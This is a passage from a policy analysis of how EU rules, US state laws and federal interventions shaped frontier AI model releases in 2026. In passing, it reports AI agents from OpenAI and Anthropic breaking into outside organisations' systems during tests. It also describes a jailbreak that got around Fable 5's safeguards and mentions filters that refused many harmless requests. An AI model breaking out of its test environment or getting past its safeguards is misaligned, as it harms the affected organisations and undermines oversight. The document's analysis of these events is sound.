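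Critics disagree about how much the company gave up. thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, but credits it for admitting the change in advance. Williams and Freund were less troubled because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also point to an escape clause in a footnote. The first version let Anthropic relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", while the second let it do so whenever a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They think it is better to drop a promise openly than to keep one the company won't honour, but they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

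In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The November delay is an example. The new policy also relies on public goals, and Anthropic judges its own progress towards them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one goal, matching outside hackers at finding ways around its filters, almost three months early.

### Separating the law's effect from the company's own

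A regulator could easily get credit for restraint that a developer would have shown anyway. Suppose a law with a 30-day standstill had covered GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI had notified the regulator in September, found the same failures in its own tests and canceled the release before the 30 days ended. The official record would show a risky model withdrawn during review, although the law had changed nothing. Similarly, if Anthropic had notified a regulator about Mythos in February, a 30-day wait would have ended long before June.

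Voluntary restraint can still be influenced by the law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's actions as first steps towards following legislation that Amodei wants Congress to pass. OpenAI cancelled its release while officials were calling for stronger oversight. Either company may have been responding partly to laws it expected (an anticipatory effect). If so, treating these decisions as what developers do without any legal threat would underestimate the influence of regulation.

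The baseline also differs between companies. A duty to publish a safety report on the day of release would have changed the launches of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, but it would have changed little for a developer that already published its reports on time. An industry-wide average could therefore hide a large effect on the companies that do least voluntarily.

A company can also change its own commitments. If a law passed in 2025 had copied Anthropic's pledge to pause but left out the escape clause, it might have looked redundant for Anthropic. By March 2026, the same law would have required something the company no longer promised. Amodei himself wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted by thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A law that only writes down current practice may therefore begin to constrain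 a developer years after it passes, when the developer wants to change its own rules.

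## What do the EU and US states require before release?

A developer that releases a frontier model in the European Union or California must describe the model's risks to a regulator or the public, but it does not need permission. A similar law takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027. These laws make mandatory much of what companies had already put in their safety frameworks, such as capability thresholds and test reports. They also add penalties, and the EU can restrict or recall a model after release.

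### Notifying the European Commission

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines this as risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely, for example to public health or security. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A hypothetical data centre that performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second would reach that number in about three days, early in a training run that lasts months. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate other models as having systemic risk, based on criteria such as test results, the number of users and the tools a model can access.

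The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. *Recital 112*, part of the Act's explanatory text and reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the deadline is early because developers plan training and set aside computing power well in advance.

Suppose a developer decides on 1 March to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and hopes to release it in October. It must notify the Commission by 15 March, about seven months before release. But the notice has to show only that the model meets the threshold, and no waiting period follows, so a developer that had already finished its model could notify the Commission one day and release the model the next.

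The developer can argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply, but the developer may still release the model. If a developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can itself designate the model as posing systemic risk. A developer with new reasons to dispute a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months. These procedures determine only which rules apply to a model, so none of them can stop the public from using it.

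Article 55 imposes four duties. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The article does not define how much risk is acceptable, and no official has to confirm that the developer has reduced it enough.

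### What the Code of Practice adds

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail how developers can show that they comply with the law. A developer that doesn't follow the Code has to show the Commission its compliance in some other adequate way. Following the Code counts in a developer's favour but is not conclusive proof of compliance.

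Signatories to the Code promise to write a safety framework much like the ones companies had already adopted. For most risks, the framework must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and describe the safeguards for each level. It must also estimate when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached. A company must disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, but the Code does not require it to involve them in those decisions.

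The company must finalize its framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the company uses all the time allowed, the AI Office has about one working week to read the framework before the model comes out. The AI Office doesn't have to respond, and the timing depends on when the company approves its own document, so this is not a true standstill period. An established developer will probably have a framework in place long before the deadline, so the two weeks matter mainly to a company releasing its first such model.

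The Code's rule on acceptable risk is the closest it comes to prohibiting a dangerous release. A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before release and may proceed only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests. Otherwise it must take measures such as withholding the model, restricting access or adding safeguards, and then assess the risks again.

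However, the company sets the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether its model meets them. Anthropic's old pledge to pause worked similarly. A signatory that abandoned such a pledge would still have to withhold a model it judged unacceptable, but it could revise its criteria. The Code requires the signatory to justify the criteria and to record every change and the reasons for it, but not to get the AI Office's consent.

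By the time of release, the company must also give the AI Office a Model Report. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, what could make that judgement wrong and how it decided to proceed. It contains the results of the relevant tests, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so officials can check the company's interpretation. It also compares the risks with and without safeguards and includes any available reports from outside evaluators.

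The full report can arrive up to 15 business days after this deadline if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and receives an interim version with the main reasons for going ahead. A developer that released a model on Monday 5 October 2026 could therefore deliver the full test results on 26 October. If the model were open-weight, anyone could have copied it during those three weeks.

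The rule is stricter for later changes. A company that deliberately changes a released model in a way that could undermine its safety case, for example by giving the model new tools, must finish a new assessment and update the report before users get the new version. This could delay an upgrade if the company would otherwise have tested it after release.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its model card. Under the Code, a signatory that did the same would have to give the AI Office at least an interim report on the day of release. The public might still have to wait, because the Code requires a published summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The regulator would therefore have better information than customers or independent researchers, who might put pressure on the company if they had it.

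### Powers to investigate and recall

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request a developer's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. It must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline for each request.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

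Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. Officials can negotiate with the developer before making these requests. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, for instance by limiting a model that is good at hacking to vetted customers, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

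The European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access or ignores a request to withdraw a model. The Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at €15 million or 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. The Commission must hear the developer before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

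For the hypothetical developer described earlier, the maximum fine equals 150 days of income from its new model. But the Act has no waiting period before release, and the fine applies instead to inadequate testing, missing documents and defiance of the Commission. Its effect on a release therefore depends on whether the developer expects officials to find fault with its safety case after release.

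The Commission would find it difficult to use its power to stop a model before release, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The notice can therefore alert the Commission to a dangerous model months before launch without giving it a clear legal basis for blocking the launch.

### Enforcement since August 2026

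The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, described supervision between those dates as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

He dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to a Chinese legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, confirmed the requests that day.

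The European Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models for information about security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. It sent another set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not publish the list of recipients, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*.

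The letters were binding, although the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". Article 91 requires the developer of a model to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't. Companies may ignore a "simple" request under the separate rules for some AI systems built on these models, according to Mondaq's article. The letters required companies only to answer questions, not to delay or change a release.

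The Commission soon used tougher language. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Journalists had asked him about the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during tests.

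cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Virkkunen also said a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous. This was her opinion, and the Act contains no such rule. A developer can release a model with dangerous capabilities if it judges that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

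By mid-October, the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Both companies had received two requests when they replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European companies and how the developers had changed their risk assessments.

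*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The models were in testing, and the Chinese commentary argues that the exclusion for research leaves unreleased models outside the safety duties. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*).

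The Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027, according to the same people. Its spokesperson said at the time that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company or used the power Regnier had described in September to restrict or recall a model.

### California, New York and Illinois

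California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for further training of a finished model. This threshold is ten times the EU's. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

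A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report covers basics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

Under California's SB 53, developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. The office doesn't review models before release. The attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to block a model's release.

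The law may influence releases most by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company commits in its framework to a test for biological weapons before every launch, skipping the test breaks the law. But the company can change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company may therefore change a commitment rather than let it delay a launch.

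The final version of New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. From 2027, large developers must publish a framework and a report on each new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law does not let the state veto a release either.

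Illinois goes further on outside scrutiny with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to the Chinese commentary, the law explicitly covers development and requires yearly third-party audits. Its main disclosure duties still begin with deployment, as in California. An auditor might discover that a company had skipped a promised test, but a yearly audit could easily come months after the model's release.

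### The lost ban on unreasonable risk

California and New York both came close to adopting a stricter rule. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The ban would also have covered most internal uses beyond training and testing.

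This was still not an approval requirement, because the developer would have judged the risk itself and released the model without waiting for an official's answer. But the attorney general could have sought a court injunction and, for some violations, a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the first penalty could have reached $20 million.

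Unlike a duty to publish, such a ban could make it illegal to release a model even if the developer had accurately described a serious danger and followed its own framework. The ban would matter most to a company with a weak framework, since SB 53 requires that company only to keep the modest promises it has made.

The word "unreasonable" is the main difficulty, because developers can't yet measure the chance that a model will help someone carry out an attack, and a court would often judge the decision only after something had gone wrong. A cautious company might delay a useful model for the same reason as Malladi's regulator, while a less cautious one might bet that prosecutors could never prove the risk was unreasonable before harm occurred.

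Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts to advise on regulation. SB 53, by the same senator, Scott Wiener, passed the following year without SB 1047's ban.

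New York's legislature revived the idea in June 2025 when it passed the RAISE Act. The first version prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent.

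The EU's Code of Practice contains a weaker form of the ban, under which signatories must not proceed when risks are unacceptable. Each company sets its own criteria for what is unacceptable, though the Commission can challenge them. Under the two American bills, a court would have applied a legal standard that the company could not change.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 arose within weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026 and treated it as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this classification required additional safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving its overseers, and that OpenAI released the model without them. If so, OpenAI broke its own framework and therefore SB 53.

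OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently over long periods, an ability it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The attorney general's office declined to say whether it was investigating.

The dispute was therefore about what a sentence in OpenAI's own policy meant. A regulator enforcing the promise would have to show that OpenAI had misread that policy, and OpenAI could remove the ambiguity from the next version. The penalty would also be small. At $10 million a day, the hypothetical developer from the earlier example would earn the maximum fine for one violation in less than two and a half hours.

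But the complaint shows how SB 53 could affect a release indirectly. The Midas Project was able to compare a published framework with a published safety report and allege a specific legal violation. Before 2026, it could only have accused OpenAI of breaking a voluntary promise. A company that expects such comparisons may add a missing safeguard before launch or write its next framework more vaguely.

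### Comparing the laws

The table sets the EU's rules beside the two state laws and the vetoed bill, using the design choices from the first section.

| Design choice | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE, as amended | California SB 1047, vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million training cost |
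| Due by release | Notice, framework, risk assessment, report to AI Office | Published framework and report | Published framework and report | Safety protocol; no unreasonable risk |
| Wait | None after notice; framework final two weeks before release | None | None | None |
| If the regulator is silent | Release may proceed | Release may proceed | Release may proceed | Release may proceed |
| Burden of proof | Commission for a fine; developer to escape classification | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
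| Stop power | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | None | None | Court injunction |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| Made public | List of models; summaries where necessary | Framework and report | Framework and report | Redacted protocol |
| Review of decisions | EU Court of Justice | State courts | State courts | State courts |

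None of the four would have made a developer wait for a government response before release. They differ most in what can happen after release. The EU has the only power in force to stop a model, and by far the largest fines.

The rules will most likely have a modest effect on releases, by changing what happens at companies that used to publish their documentation late. Since January 2026, a developer that launched a model in California without a model card, as xAI did with Grok 4, would risk a penalty. A signatory of the EU Code would need to give the AI Office at least an interim report. Either rule could lead a developer to finish the documents earlier or delay the launch until they were ready.

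A larger effect is harder to establish. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later in the month Regnier spoke of recalls, while the Commission was examining how the most advanced developers managed their models' risks. The threat of a recall may have made OpenAI more cautious, although the company attributed the decision to its own tests. Internal launch plans could help settle the question, and Article 91 lets the Commission request them if it needs them to check compliance.

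## What happened when the US government intervened in releases in 2026?

No US federal law requires a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that made government review of new models voluntary. But later that month the federal government used its power over exports to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and two weeks after that it persuaded OpenAI to hold back another model from the public.

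### From a reporting duty to voluntary tests

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to send the government their safety test results, but they could release a model without waiting for a reply. Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. His administration called the notification requirement overly burdensome, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

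The government could still test models if their developers agreed. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, had access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release under agreements with the two companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In May 2026 the department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the testing, but the agreements gave it no power to delay a launch if a model did badly.

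Some officials wanted the government to see every new model first, but without the power to block it. The order Trump signed a month later took roughly this form.

### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), focuses on models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under Section 3(a), agencies must develop a classified benchmark of these abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can't work out for itself whether its model is covered, as it can with the EU's and California's computation thresholds, so it may have to ask officials.

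Section 3(b) directs agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The review comes before this limited release, not before public release as many news reports said. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer planning to give its partners a model on 1 October could give officials access on 1 September or on 20 September. The order does not require the developer to wait if the tests are unfinished, so this is not a standstill period.

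Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. But agencies keep all their powers under other laws under section 5, so a department could still demand a licence under one of those laws. Section 5 also prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government in court, so a developer could not sue on the basis of section 3(c). Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department demanded that Anthropic get a licence.

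### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. In April, Anthropic had limited a different model, Mythos Preview, to partners. An article on Mondaq calls that model Mythos 5 too.

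In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

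The administration reportedly tried persuasion before it used the law. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and had failed. The timing is unclear, but Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that officials asked the company to pull Fable off the market voluntarily, which would put at least one request after the launch.

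The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's article. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Transformer argues that officials knew Anthropic had no other way to comply and wanted to stop American users too.

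On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for three days before losing access for about 18 days.

### An approval requirement for one company

US export rules can treat access by a foreign national inside the country as an export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic would need permission to export either model or make it available to foreign nationals anywhere, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sometimes imposes such requirements through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular product now needs a licence. Mondaq's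 article describes the restriction on Anthropic as consistent with this practice, and as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier AI model.

The directive created an approval requirement, but it applied to one company and took effect after the models were released. It also set no deadline for a decision, so the models stayed off the market for as long as officials did not respond.

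The federal intervention was much more costly to defy or endure than the state laws. For the hypothetical developer that earns $10 million a day, an 18-day suspension would cost $180 million, or 180 times the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53.

The directive may also have changed how Anthropic prepares for similar orders. The company has since updated its privacy policy to say it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, according to Mondaq. With that information, it could obey such an order without shutting out Americans.

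### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to obtain information about software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said the directive gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tested the Amazon findings, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. The company concluded that the jailbreak had given access to routine defensive work, which its filters blocked only because it had deliberately set them to refuse many harmless requests. It added that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant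 to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

The Amazon report convinced the administration that more serious jailbreaks were imminent, and Anthropic had itself warned that models of this class could do great damage in the wrong hands, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. An official told Axios that Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This argument doesn't depend on whether older models could reproduce Amazon's results. Even if the safeguards were good, a short delay could be worthwhile if agencies used it to fix their systems.

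Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the action. Anthropic's comparison with other models supports him on the Amazon report, though the company had a stake in the result. The government did not publish its evidence when it issued the directive, so outsiders could not judge the wider threat.

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

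The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, computing power for government research, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak's rating would depend on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily someone could find it.

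The directive clearly constrained when Anthropic could offer Fable 5 and to whom, since the company was already selling the model and wanted to continue. The directive's effect on safeguards is harder to isolate, because Anthropic had said at launch that it expected jailbreaks and would work to reduce them. Without the directive, it might have built a similar classifier while still selling Fable 5, perhaps with fewer false alarms.

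### The request to OpenAI

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. If that is right, the failed request to Anthropic probably came after 9 June.

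OpenAI agreed, and the next day it released GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models to a small group of partners. About 20 customers had approval, according to Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI sent names to the government and received feedback on them. It expected to expand the list the following week.

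CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that everyone would get the models on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this in a statement to Axios' *Scoop*: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models. A week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

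OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributes the limited preview to the government's request. The company objected that such a process keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and cyber defenders, and said the process should not become the long-term default. According to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

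The request therefore probably changed who could use the model first, but it may have had less effect on the date of the general release. GPT-5.6 Sol was below the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework, but the company said uncertainty about the model's uses justified a phased release. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI also planned two more weeks of testing by human experts before the full launch. If the company would have run those tests anyway and kept the model from the public during them, the request added little or no delay.

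### Did OpenAI agree because of Anthropic's order?

The sequence of events suggests that Anthropic's experience influenced OpenAI's decision to comply. Anthropic reportedly refused a government request, and both its models became unavailable within days of launch. Two weeks later, with Fable 5 still unavailable, OpenAI received its own request and accepted terms it openly disliked. It called the preview the "strongest path to broader availability", which implies that refusing might have led to less availability. Mondaq's article describes the voluntary framework as backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

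The earlier inequality shows how likely an order had to be for that threat alone to make agreeing worthwhile. Suppose OpenAI expected to lose 13 days of general sales by agreeing, and 18 days if it refused and the government issued an order. Refusing would have cost more only if the chance of an order was above 13/18, or about 72 percent. The most advanced rival model was off the market, so customers had fewer alternatives. If this halved the sales lost by agreeing, a 36 percent chance would have been enough. Sales to the preview customers would reduce the figure further. OpenAI could not have known on 26 June that Anthropic's suspension would end after 18 days, and it may have feared a longer one.

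OpenAI also had reasons to agree besides the threat. It had worked with government testers before the Fable order and believed some uncertainty about the model remained. It was also helping to design the new framework and could expect more influence by cooperating. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). A company may want that to win contracts or favourable policies, even if it doesn't fear an order.

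Two cases are not enough to tell these motives apart, but an OpenAI launch plan from before 12 June might be. If the plan already limited access to a few selected customers for two weeks, the threat of an order explains little. If it scheduled a general release for 26 June, the government changed the plan, though OpenAI might still have agreed out of goodwill. Without such a plan, fear of an order remains a plausible but unproven cause.

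### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework required by the June order at the start of August but did not publish it. The order classifies only the benchmark and the threshold for covered models. An official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" the rest just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August, staff went through the document with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Attendees could not scan or photograph it, so they have had to rely partly on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026).

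People briefed at the meetings described the framework's contents to Axios for another *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. One source said the definition of a frontier model amounts to the government telling companies that they know what it means. During the 30-day review, the framework limits employees' access to the model and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who has used it. Officials from several agencies conduct the review, and no single office is in charge.

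Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage shows more accurately what customers will receive, including the safeguards. It also leaves the developer less time to fix a problem before the planned launch, so a bad result is more likely to cause a delay.

The framework leaves out open-weight models altogether, although those are the ones that nobody can recall after release.

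People who otherwise disagree about regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook known only to tech companies could not protect the public, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about burdensome regulation, called the result a "de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

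Secrecy can also weaken the framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports an industry worry that companies left out of the briefings may not volunteer for review because they don't know enough about it. The Congressional Research Service identifies further gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

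### British testing and later releases

The UK's AISI often tests American models before release, as it did with Fable 5. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until US agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. An official said the government wanted to secure American systems first and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

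Anthropic did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, saying it was available only to a set of US organisations, but AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The request did not delay any public launch mentioned in the reports, but it could reduce how much outside testing a model receives. If US agencies took the full 30 days, AISI might get a model too late to influence its safeguards.

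The administration reversed the request in October, so developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Trump's new AI task force also said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The framework that companies saw in August had no process for reporting such incidents publicly.

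Later launches also began with limited access, though the government's role varied. Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with access for paying customers to follow within days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing after finding that the model might reach the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI made that decision itself, under its own framework.

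OpenAI rated Astra as more dangerous than GPT-5.6, but Astra's limited release was planned to last days, compared with two weeks for GPT-5.6. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had already delayed Astra and restricted its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. Still, the length of a limited release is a poor guide to how risky a model is or how closely officials examined it.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon is a better example of government testing built into a launch plan. Google announced the model at the end of September without a date for general release, saying that testing with US agencies and a small group of partners would come first, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet*. No order required Google to wait, but the voluntary review could still delay the release if the government's tests took longer than those run by Google and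 its partners.

### Discretion without a statute

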